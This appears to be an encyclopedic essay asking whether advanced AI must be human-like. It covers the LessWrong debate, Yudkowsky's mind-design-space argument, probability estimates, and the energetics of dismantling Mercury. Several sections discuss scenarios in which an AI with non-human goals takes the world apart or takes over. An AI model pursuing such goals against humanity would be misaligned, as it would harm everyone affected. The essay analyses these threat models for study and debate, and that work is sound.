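# Whether advanced AI must be human-like, and whether a non-human-like AI could reshape planets

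## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what otherwise takes human thought. Much of the argument about its future concerns machines, not yet built, that could outdo people at nearly every kind of work, including science and engineering. One recurring claim is that such a machine must resemble human beings, because anything clever enough to run a laboratory or an economy would have to think, want, and perhaps feel more or less as people do. Another is that an AI could have almost nothing of human psychology and still be able to rebuild a planet, and that this kind is likelier to arrive. The dispute goes back at least to an exchange in 2010. Rebuilding a planet is less fanciful than it sounds, since people have worked out on paper how one might take Mercury apart for raw material.

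Nobody can judge either claim as it stands, because "resemble" and "advanced" each cover several things.

### Four ways to resemble a person

An AI counts as human-like, or anthropomorphic, if it resembles people in any of four ways. It may behave like a person, chatting, hesitating and making the mistakes a person would make. It may have human concepts, so that something inside it corresponds to what people mean by a dog or a promise. It may have a human-like cognitive architecture, a term that Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, reserves for the fixed mechanisms of a mind, as opposed to the memories that change over its lifetime. Or it may have human motives, such as fear, pride, boredom or the wish for company. It is always worth naming which likeness is meant, because an AI can have one without the others.

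ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, had a little of the outward behaviour and nothing else. The program looked for keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's own phrases back as questions, in the manner of a therapist. Users credited it with understanding anyway. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on how people read minds into AI, describe this "ELIZA effect" as seeing more understanding, empathy or intelligence in a program than its mechanisms justify. It is a case of anthropomorphism in the sense of an error: attributing human traits to a system without evidence that it has them. (Freire and colleagues use the word more widely, for any such attribution, warranted or not.)

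Researchers now use the word anthropomimesis, as distinct from anthropomorphism, for design choices such as giving a chatbot a name and a warm voice. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) follows Shevlin in using anthropomimesis for the system's features and anthropomorphism for its users' responses. A user's strong impression that a machine has a mind is therefore evidence first about the user, and further work is needed before treating it as evidence about the machine.

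Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, separate kinds of human-likeness using the cognitive scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. A machine can match people at one level and differ at the others. For instance, it might reach human-like judgements through representations that no person has. Marr's scheme has no separate level for motives, which matter a great deal to what a powerful system would do.

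Ying and colleagues also distinguish *human-like* from *human-level*. A program that proves theorems as accurately as a mathematician, but by methods no mathematician uses, is human-level at that task without being human-like. If a program makes mistakes and is unsure where people are, it can be human-like even when its accuracy is below human level.

Test scores often blur this. The same researchers took 30 items from each of nine common AI benchmarks, on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and social support, and put them to 117 people. On average the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time, but on the social-support items they agreed only 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An AI with a perfect score on those items would answer differently from most people, so a high score is not enough to establish even likeness in behaviour, the easiest of the four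 to observe.

### Capability without psychology

The most useful starting point for defining "advanced" is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common, and found an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. They summarized these features as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." General capability means the same thing, the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings, regardless of how the agent works internally.

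They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent is any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. The environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number for how good the current situation is. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable agent picks this up after some rounds and changes its guess. The player could be a gambler or a few lines of statistics, and equal winnings would earn an equal score. The overall measure adds up such scores:

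$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ runs over computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed bound, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The formula gives simpler environments more weight. No computer can calculate $K$ in general, so anyone using this definition as a test would have to approximate it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weights.

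The formula has no term for emotion, consciousness or a human style of thought, whatever the weights. Legg and Hutter intended this. They treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities, some of which humans may lack, and call their approach "unabashedly functional". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses a later definition by Wang alongside theirs. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which also leaves out human psychology.

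It would be too quick to conclude that capability and psychology are independent. To critics who raised emotion and consciousness, Legg and Hutter answered that such things matter exactly as far as they affect performance, and they allowed that emotions perhaps do. Someone can accept their definition and still believe that only a being with feelings could ever score well. With the definition in hand, that belief becomes a claim about the world which could prove false. Compare Rosenbloom's richest level of intelligence, "full-spectrum", which includes feelings, purposes that truly matter to the agent, and socialisation. If "advanced" meant full-spectrum, advanced AI would have to be human-like in several respects by definition, and nobody would have learned anything about machines. (Rosenbloom himself counts two leaner levels as intelligence as well.)

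Others object that the definition is too broad. The essay *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a gift of a billion dollars would greatly raise a person's ability to achieve goals without making them any cleverer. This is a fair objection to the word "intelligence" but a weaker one to "general capability", because reshaping a planet takes resources as well as intelligence, and a system that starts with few resources has to be able to get more.

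### Why a planet

Planetary engineering means deliberately changing a planet's matter, climate or orbit on a scale comparable with the planet itself. Making Mars habitable would qualify, as would moving the Earth away from the Sun by repeatedly steering large asteroids past the Earth. The second has been proposed as a defence against the Sun's slow brightening.

The definition requires a minimum physical effect but no particular purpose. Definitions of geoengineering, the branch that concerns climate, sometimes include a purpose. Physics World quotes the Royal Society's definition of it as "deliberate large-scale manipulation of the planetary environment to counteract anthropogenic climate change". EnvJustice's *geoengineering climate engineering* (2015) reports Fleming's 2010 objection that a stated purpose cannot constrain a practice defined by its global scale. His point also applies to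 AI. Settlers who wanted farmland and a machine with a quota of solar panels to fill could carry out the same earthworks, and an observer who saw only the earthworks could not tell who or what had made them.

"Deliberate" has to stay in the definition, because otherwise it would cover the changes industry has already made to the Earth's climate as a by-product. But "deliberate" can mean only that the system steers towards the change and would correct course if things went wrong. Such steering need not involve anything a person would recognise as wanting.

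Another advantage of the threshold is that an AI can't meet it just by talking convincingly. Successors to the chatbot ELIZA may pass for engineers in conversation, but moving a planet's worth of rock takes correct physics, industry that can build more industry, and plans that survive years of breakdowns. An AI that could direct such work would be generally capable on any reasonable reading. However, an AI could fall far short of this threshold and still be very advanced and very dangerous.

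### "Must" and "more probable"

The claim that advanced AI must be human-like covers every possible advanced AI, so a single sound counterexample refutes it. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* illustrates how easily such a claim can fail by supposing that designing a mind involves a billion yes-or-no choices, which gives at least $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible designs. Each design is another chance for a statement about all of them to be false, or for a statement that at least one has some property to be true.

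The number of possible designs is suggestive, but it proves little by itself, since some properties follow from capability. Presumably every mind that can run a long project has some form of memory, however many designs there are. Someone who thinks human motives also follow from capability can accept the number and still ask for an example of a capable mind without them.

Whether a counterexample works depends on what "must" means. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that if such a table let an agent succeed across a wide range of environments, the agent would be highly intelligent by their measure. This imagined agent is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity. But nobody could build the table, and most people who say "must" presumably mean machines that physics and budgets allow,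 so a counterexample to their claim has to be a machine that could exist.

An AI counts as human-like if it resembles humans in any one of the four respects, so only a capable system that resembles humans in none of them would refute the broadest version of the claim. Any capable system without human motives, even one that talks like a person, would refute the narrower claim that advanced AI must have human *motives*.

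A counterexample cannot show which kind of AI is more probable. Counting possible designs cannot either, because people will build only a tiny fraction of them, and engineers build what they have the data, money and customers for. The question is whether, among the AIs that ever become able to rework a planet, more will be non-human-like than human-like. Someone can have a view on that even if they think it very improbable that any AI will gain that ability. They can also consistently believe that advanced AI need not be human-like but probably will be, because people keep making it from material that humans produced.

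Ying and colleagues argue that human-like AI is useful because people find it easier to predict and work with, and because it can stand in for people in simulations. But they note that copying human patterns of error may be counterproductive for tasks like proving theorems or predicting protein structures. Planetary engineering looks much more like these tasks, at least until the AI has to cooperate with the people who own the planet.

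### How present systems learn

Since probability depends on what people build, the methods they use now are evidence. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are programs that use a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a procedure repeatedly measures how far each output is from the desired one and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood.

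A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Repeatedly choosing one, adding it to the text and running the network again produces sentences, and eventually essays or computer programs.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes how the model acts, for instance by training it on sample answers of the kind the developer wants. Developers often use reinforcement learning at this stage: the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The score is the same reward signal as in Legg and Hutter's framework.

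In pre-training, a network that learns to predict human writing has to pick up its patterns, but reinforcement learning can reward code for working whether or not a person would have written it that way. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more initial training, while improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Whether this shift makes AI less human-like depends on what the training rewards, and in many cases it rewards pleasing human raters.

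Training a network only to predict can produce something like concepts. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the state of the board, and when the experimenters altered that representation, its moves changed. The review cautions that being able to decode information from a network does not show that the network uses it robustly, and that two networks with similar internal geometry may be sensitive to different things. The Othello result is stronger than most such findings because the experimenters intervened on the representation, though it concerns only a board of 64 squares.

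Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency and intentionality that users attribute to them. They leave open whether artificial minds are possible, which they consider outside the scope of their review, but they see no reason to assume that such minds, if possible, would resemble human minds in organisation or experience. An AI without a human-like mind might therefore have no mind at all, or an unfamiliar kind of mind.

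The surveys they cite show a similar split between present and future AI. In 2020, 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. These opinions are about experience of any kind, and an AI's experience could be unlike a human's.

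## The 2010 exchange and the argument from the space of possible minds

The 2010 exchange took place on LessWrong, a website for discussing reasoning and the future of AI, and grew out of a conversation about advertising. In *Open Thread, September 2010* (2010), a page for miscellaneous topics, a commenter called JamesAndrix suggested that people worried about AI should learn from marketers, who change minds with less effort than long debates require. A campaign could build on science fiction, since audiences already understand the idea of machines taking over the world. It would only have to persuade them that this could really happen and that somebody was working on a solution.

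Another commenter, ata, objected that the story audiences find easy to imagine is the wrong one, in which AIs take over because they "hate us or resent us or desire higher status than us". Those motives would require what ata called "implausibly human-like cognitive architectures". In ata's alternative, an AI immediately takes the world apart to use its mass for something else, because its goals are nothing like human goals. The commenter expected people to find this much less vivid, "even if it is more probable", but gave no argument that it is more probable.

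The inaccuracy did not bother JamesAndrix much, because someone who pays for asteroid defence to stop an asteroid destroying a city has roughly the right idea, even if the greater danger is an asteroid that kills everyone. Vladimir_Nesov thought that publishing good arguments for the whole position might work better than nudging people towards it. But JamesAndrix had a television commercial in mind and could not think how to fit in the claim that human-like values are a tiny part of all possible values.

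Then jacob_cannell, who had been asking what such a campaign could add to the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, disputed the premise. He found the scenario with human-like architectures "vastly more probable" than the one in which the world is dismantled. He wrote that people might well have an anthropomorphic bias, but that the bias might also be a self-fulfilling prophecy. ata replied that if people managed to copy human brains into computers first, the result would be more like an enhanced human taking over. Otherwise, ata saw no reason why a public that expects status-hungry machines would make engineers more likely to build status drives into them.

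jacob_cannell answered that copying a brain is only the far end of a continuum. It needs scanning technology that lags well behind electronics, whereas engineers could get a human-like AI by loosely reverse engineering the brain. He added that any AI will in practice have to understand human language to become highly intelligent, and that the capacities needed for real linguistic thinking heavily constrain the design. Human-like AI would also be easier to build and more useful to people. But a human-like architecture did not have to include human emotions or status drives, and he gave the example of alexithymia, a condition in which people have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings.

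Alexithymia is a weak example, because people who have it generally do have emotions. But the concession behind it matters, because it shows that the two disagreed less about motives than they seemed to. jacob_cannell predicted that AI would resemble humans in architecture and, through language, in concepts. He did not predict that it would have human motives, and an AI with a brain-like architecture but no human sympathies could take the world apart as readily as any other AI.

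He never really answered ata's question about the prophecy. If human-like AI is easier to build and more useful, engineers will build it whatever the public expects. His case is probably stronger without the feedback loop, because it then rests on engineering and demand, which people can check. His prediction about language has held up well in one respect, since the leading systems of 2026 are language models.

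They were also comparing a broad category, "human-like cognitive architectures", with a single detailed scenario in which an AI immediately dismantles the world. An AI can lack every human trait and still leave the planet alone. So jacob_cannell could be right that his scenario was more probable than ata's even if most highly capable AIs turn out not to be human-like.

### Humanity as a dot

ata's confidence makes more sense in the light of an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had made two years before. Back in 2001 Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had analysed ways in which AI and human psychology were likely to differ. The better-known version is a short essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008).

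When people ask Yudkowsky what AIs will be like, he tells them it is a trick question, because it implies that AIs form a natural class. He compares having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. Humans do form a natural class, because they all share a brain architecture. They even share some machinery with plants. ATP synthase, a molecular machine with a rotating part, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, because so much else depends on it that almost any change would be fatal. AIs have nothing comparable in common, so two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

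He then describes a map of possible minds, drawn as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which may be much cleverer than humans but are still recognisable as people. A wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds minds in general, including AIs too odd for any of the inner regions. Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* has a slightly different version, with a circle for all biological life around the one for humans.

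The space of possible minds is part of a larger space of optimisation processes, meaning anything that reliably steers outcomes towards a narrow set of results. Yudkowsky's example of an optimisation process that isn't a mind is natural selection, which designs complex machinery. One reader complained, fairly, that the essay gives no test for telling minds from non-minds, but general capability as Legg and Hutter define it doesn't depend on that distinction. Natural selection has altered a planet by producing the photosynthetic bacteria that oxygenated the Earth's atmosphere. This was not planetary engineering, since nothing was steering towards an oxygen-rich atmosphere.

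Yudkowsky then makes a counting argument, an earlier version of the one about a billion yes-or-no choices. Up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ minds can be specified in a trillion bits, and a claim that all minds do something, or that none do, is false if even one of them is an exception. He concludes that people should resist making such claims. He thinks they make them because they imagine themselves in the mind's place, ask what they would do, and generalize from the answer. He recommends asking instead what a particular mind will do as a result of how it is made.

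How much the counting proves depends on an assumption about independence. Suppose each of $N$ designs had a small chance $\varepsilon$ of lacking some property, independently of all the others. Then the probability that every design has the property would be

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N}\approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

With $N$ as large as Yudkowsky's, this is practically zero even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion trillion. But designs are not independent when the same law applies to all of them. A commenter on the essay pointed out that no mind of a trillion bits can tell, for every possible computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. Turing proved this for all programs at once, so it holds for all $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ designs. The commenter said the argument works for a property that corresponds to a particular bit in the design but is unconvincing for higher-level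 properties.

Having human motives is a very high-level property. The number of possible minds therefore doesn't show whether "every highly capable mind has human motives" is like a claim about one bit, which would certainly be false of some minds, or like a claim that holds because of a law. Yudkowsky's essay does at least put the burden on anyone who believes in such a law to say what it is.

Will Newsome, one of the readers who tried, argued that minds converge as they become more intelligent. He said that they all have to approximate the same theory of good decisions, that curiosity is a precondition of intelligence, and that social species that interact repeatedly will tend to evolve cooperation and perhaps altruism. He admitted that these were intuitions rather than finished arguments. Another commenter replied that human values depend on our entire evolutionary history, and that selfishness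 seems just as good a candidate for a stable end point. Newsome seems right about planning and curiosity, at least if curiosity just means gathering useful information. His case for altruism is much weaker for AI, because it describes species whose members evolve among rivals and partners of similar strength, and a single system trained by a company has no such history.

Phil Goetz accepted that the space of minds is very large but objected to the petunia comparison. He pointed out that ATP synthase is a building block, and that *Hamlet* does not resemble a restaurant menu just because both contain the word "the". He's right that sharing a part does not make two things alike overall. But the same reasoning also weakens some arguments for human-like AI, because a program that shares one component with the brain may still differ from it in most ways.

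### Counting minds without a ruler

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, described minds as occupying a space before Yudkowsky did, in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds." According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted people to study the similarities and differences between systems instead of sorting them into minds and non-minds. He thought the space had many discontinuities, rather than being a smooth continuum or divided into just two categories. He proposed surveying what different minds can do and then explaining the results by the kinds of "virtual machine" they run, meaning how they process information, regardless of their physical makeup.

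Several of Sloman's dividing lines concern motives. Some systems act on a goal immediately, while others can put it off, and some have motives about their motives. Other lines separate systems that can model other minds from those that cannot, and reprogrammable systems from fixed ones. A mind could be human-like in some of these respects and alien in the rest, so describing it this way is more informative than giving a single distance from the human mind. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, an essay that builds on Sloman's work, likewise locates intelligence in the architecture that processes information rather than in a score or a profile of abilities.

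Yampolskiy makes the idea formal. If a mind is software, it is a string of binary digits, and each such string is also a whole number. Copying a mind $M$ whose favourite number is $N$, and changing the copy's favourite number to $N+1$, produces a different mind, and repeating this produces infinitely many. In a second proof, the minds have the same knowledge but pause for different lengths of time after every step of computation, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on. Yampolskiy contrasts this infinity with the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived, and describes human minds as a small subset of constant size.

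The second proof works equally well starting from a faithful copy of a human mind. Adding a delay of one nanosecond, then two, then three, and so on gives infinitely many minds with human concepts, architecture and motives that differ only in speed. Human-like and non-human-like minds are then both infinite in number and could be paired off with none left over, so the proof does not show that nearly all minds are non-human-like. Any claim about what fraction of minds are human-like requires first deciding how much weight to give each mind.

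The minds on an infinite list can't all have the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite, never one. Limiting the list to designs of at most a trillion bits makes equal probabilities possible, but the answer then depends on the cut-off and on the code used to write the designs. Weights that fall as designs get longer, like those Legg and Hutter gave to environments, would also add up properly, but nobody has a reason to think that engineers choose AIs by the length of their descriptions. Yampolskiy proposes a new field that would study, among other things, the probability distribution over the space of minds. Yet he also expects that field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds", and he can't say "most" without already assuming a distribution.

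### How designs get picked

Later discussions on LessWrong addressed this gap. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, opened a thread for rereading Yudkowsky's essay, in which stcredzero asked about the AIs that a few tens of thousands of researchers could produce in the near future. That set is finite and small, although its members might lie far apart. Another commenter doubted that anyone would ever create suffering simulated minds, since so few possible programs would count as such. But wedrifid replied that the odds were "almost entirely unrelated" to their share of possible programs, because such a mind would exist only if someone chose to create it or made a comparatively small mistake while trying to build a friendly AI.

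More recent critics have put the objection more sharply. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who counts talk of a randomly chosen mind among arguments "full of holes" and accuses Yudkowsky of failing to imagine how far people can shape what AI becomes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares depends on "vague theoretical arguments" where they expected evidence. Both criticisms would be fair if the map of minds were offered as a forecast.

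In 2008 Yudkowsky did not present the argument as a random draw from the space of possible minds. His essay warns against generalising about all minds, and his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* describes humanity's task as choosing one particular optimisation process with good effects. The later restatement on Arbital allows for claims about what *most* designs are like, and adds that anyone who dislikes a common property can look for an unusual design without it. By the same reasoning, if most designs lacked human motives, engineers who wanted those motives could still look for an exception.

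Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputes the map of possible minds itself. Real data with many dimensions almost always cluster on thin surfaces that take up almost none of the available volume, and Pope expects real intelligences to do the same. For example, nearly every possible arrangement of coloured dots is noise, and the photographs people take are a tiny, highly structured subset.

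A reader answered that Yudkowsky could accept all this. Even if minds vary along 40 dimensions instead of billions, humanity is still a dot in that space if humans differ from one another on only three of them and are alike on the other 37. Pope replied that a network's training data contribute far more information to the resulting mind than its architecture does, so networks trained on human data can end up similar to people without copying the brain. The progress of language models supports his view on behaviour and concepts. It is weaker evidence about motives, and it is an open question how far it applies to systems whose training relies on other data.

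An earlier reply to Yudkowsky's essay reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its writer argued that a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would have something like a clever wolf's mind. Minds therefore come mostly from what they learn, and the first AIs would be close to human minds. The writer added that if the most workable route to AI turned out to be brain-like, it would be "silly not to anthropomorphize". Someone objected that a wolf raised by Einsteins doesn't become Einstein. Both points are right, and together they suggest that human data produce a human-like mind only in a learner able to absorb them.

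The sampling objection also has a limit, because developers choose a training procedure and data, not the exact mind that results. The distribution of AIs therefore depends both on what developers intend and on how training misses its target. If the misses mostly stay near the human examples, unintended AIs will be fairly human-like too. But if training accepts anything that earns a high score, the misses could spread much further, and the size of the space becomes relevant again. Which of these happens depends on the learning methods, and a description of the space of possible minds can't settle it.

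### The comparison in numbers

The 2010 dispute ran together how often people will build human-like AI and how likely such an AI is to become able to rework a planet. Write $H$ for an AI with human-like motives, $N$ for one without them, and $C$ for the ability to do planetary engineering. Among AIs that have the ability, the odds of human-like motives are

$$\frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(N\mid C)}=\frac{P(H)\,P(C\mid H)}{P(N)\,P(C\mid N)}$$

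The numbers below are invented to show how the answer changes with the assumptions. The first row is for a mind picked uniformly at random from a bounded set in which one in a million has human-like motives. Most of the other minds in the set would be useless at everything, so a human-like mind is assumed to be a thousand times as likely to have the ability to reshape planets. The other two rows are for the systems developers build, 70% of which are assumed to have human-like motives.

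| How designs get picked | $P(H)$ | $P(C\mid H)$ | $P(C\mid N)$ | Human-like product | Other product | Human-like share of capable AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
| Developers' choices | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 54% |
| Developers' choices, larger gap in ability | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 37% |

If every possible mind is equally likely to be drawn, a mind able to reshape planets is about a thousand times more likely to be non-human-like than human-like, even though non-human-like minds are assumed to be less likely to have that ability. For the odds to be even, human-like minds would have to be about a million times likelier to have it. If the draw instead reflects what developers build, human-like AI comes out slightly ahead, but doubling one of the assumed numbers puts it behind again. If 70%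 of the AIs built are human-like, the odds are even when an AI without human-like motives is about 2.3 times as likely to have the ability as one with them.

So neither side of the 2010 exchange could have won by settling only what people will build. jacob_cannell's reasons, ease and usefulness, bear on $P(H)$. These reasons would support his conclusion about capable AIs only if human-like systems were not much worse at the task. Such systems might be much worse, since the AI that people most enjoy talking to need not be the best at industrial planning. ata's reasons had little bearing on either number.

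The figures also depend on the kind of likeness $H$ refers to. If $H$ meant human-like in *any* of the four respects, the probability that developers build a human-like AI might be 95%, given how many systems talk like people. For the two groups to be equally likely to produce an AI with the ability, a non-human-like AI would then have to be 19 times as likely to have it as a human-like one. Someone who says that advanced AI will "probably be human-like" could therefore be making a fairly safe prediction about conversation or a much riskier one about motives.

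### Picturing a person, picturing a machine

ata and jacob_cannell both took it for granted that most people imagine advanced AI as human-like, and their evidence was mainly films. Writing about AI also contains examples. Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as having "humanlike adaptability and creativity", and presents AI research as a way of holding up a mirror to our own intelligence. The phrase could mean human-level adaptability or adaptability of a human kind, and readers could easily take in the second while agreeing to the first.

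Examples show that the habit exists but not how common it is. A good survey would measure which human traits people expect a very capable AI to have, with separate questions about behaviour and motives. The surveys of philosophers and AI researchers described earlier covered only consciousness. A good study of AI papers would separate technical vocabulary from belief, because engineers call parts of their programs "memory" or "attention" without thinking that the programs remember or attend as people do.

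People also make the opposite mistake. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "mechanomorphism" to mean thinking of an AI as a "mere machine" that must be rigid, blind and uncreative. It rejects both mistakes even when they favour the book's conclusion. The prediction that overworked AIs will want revenge is anthropomorphism, because it assumes human emotions without an argument. The prediction that an AI will blindly carry on with its task and wipe out humanity, without ever knowing that people wanted something else, is mechanomorphism, because an AI good at predicting the world would know exactly what they had wanted. *The Matrix* combines the two mistakes, with machines so coldly logical that human emotion disgusts them.

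The chess champion Garry Kasparov fell into mechanomorphism and then recognized his mistake. In 1989 he said it was ridiculous to think a computer might become world champion, because no program would have the necessary intuition and imagination. In 1996 he played IBM's computer Deep Blue, and in the first game it gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match and lost the next, in 1997.

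Deep Blue had found the pawn sacrifice by searching through huge numbers of continuations and judging the resulting positions with a fairly crude formula. It had no love of chess and no wish to prove itself. A young player who lost those motives would probably give up the game, and Kasparov seems to have expected that a machine without human intuition would likewise play badly, as a human without it would. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood in it. Kasparov was partly right about intuition, since later chess programs play better with a neural network that judges positions at a glance, but he was wrong to think there was no other way to find such moves.

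*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026), a review of work in cognitive science and AI, disputes the common division between real human understanding and mere pattern matching by machines. It argues that the two have similarities in architecture and process. If this is correct, some current systems have a more human-like architecture than their critics think. That would not give them human motives, however, and Deep Blue played chess at a championship level without human motives or a human-like architecture.

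Deep Blue shows that world-class chess does not require a human-like mind. But it could only play chess, where the rules never change and the pieces never break down, and reshaping a planet is a very different kind of problem.

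## Dismantling Mercury: what reshaping a planet requires

Cyanobacteria, which gave the Earth its oxygen, are single cells with no brain or psychology. They use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide, and release oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, that oxygen began to accumulate in an atmosphere that had held almost none. It rusted exposed iron, poisoned many of the microbes then alive and, much later, made animals possible. Cyanobacteria had no motives, so a planet-wide effect does not require motives, human or otherwise.

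What the bacteria did have was sunlight and the ability to copy themselves. The fastest cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder about how fast automated industry could grow. A cell weighing $10^{-15}$ kg that kept up this pace for 100 doublings would have a trillion tonnes of descendants in a little over eight days. The real change took hundreds of millions of years, because nutrients ran short and because dissolved iron and volcanic gases used up much of the oxygen. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, describes how such growth levels off with the logistic equation from population biology:

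$$\frac{dN}{dt}=R\,N\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of replicators, $R$ is their fastest growth rate and $K$ is the number the environment can support. Growth is exponential while $N$ is small and falls to zero as $N$ approaches $K$. Any plan that relies on self-copying machines needs a value for $K$.

The bacteria are a poor precedent for engineering, because nothing guided the process and natural selection preserves only what is soon useful. A mine on Mercury is useful only once a launcher, a factory and a way of beaming power back are all working, so natural selection could not preserve a half-finished system. Someone can therefore accept that bacteria reshaped Earth by producing oxygen and still insist that engineering a planet takes a human-like mind.

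### The plan

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan for deliberately dismantling a planet. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using a few hours of its star's output, which makes the lack of any sign harder to explain. To collect that energy, they propose a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Mercury is the obvious source of material because it is rich in metal and already close to the Sun.

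They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. It has had some successes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits that it hand-picked its examples, and the method might look less reliable if failures were included.

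Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually copy anything that exists in nature and that any task people can perform can be automated. From this they conclude that self-replicating machines and AI will be possible at some point in "the next few millennia". They don't insist on a particular sort of AI, and mention programmed cells and modified animal brains as alternatives to ordinary robots. They simply suppose that humanity has a burning desire to colonise the universe.

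The work goes round in a loop. Machines powered by one square kilometre of solar panels dig up rock, and electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers throw it into space. Factories turn the material into mirrors and generators, which go into orbit around the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury to pay for more digging. The assumptions are as follows:

- A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector arrives at Mercury as usable energy.
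- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and waste.
- Five years pass between digging up the rock and having a working collector in orbit.
- Half of the planet is suitable material for collectors.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

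A rough check by hand gives a similar answer. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries 9,159 watts per square metre, a figure given in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that criticises the plan. The first square kilometre therefore supplies the launchers with

$$\frac{10^{6}\times 9159}{3\times 10}\approx 3\times 10^{8}\ \text{W}$$

Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so this is enough to launch 34 kg a second, or roughly a million tonnes a year. Half of that mass, spread at the planned 3.92 kg per square metre, makes about 136 square kilometres of new collectors. If everything launched in a five-year period starts working at the end of that period, the collecting area grows nearly 700-fold every five years and dismantling Mercury takes about 27 years. If each kilogram starts working five years after its own launch, it takes about 36 years,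 and the published figure falls between these two estimates.

Energy is not the scarce thing. Mercury's binding energy, meaning the energy needed to pull all its matter apart against its own gravity, is about $1.8\times 10^{30}$ joules, and the Sun gives out $3.8\times 10^{26}$ joules every second:

$$\frac{1.8\times 10^{30}}{3.8\times 10^{26}}\approx 4{,}700\ \text{seconds}\approx 79\ \text{minutes}$$

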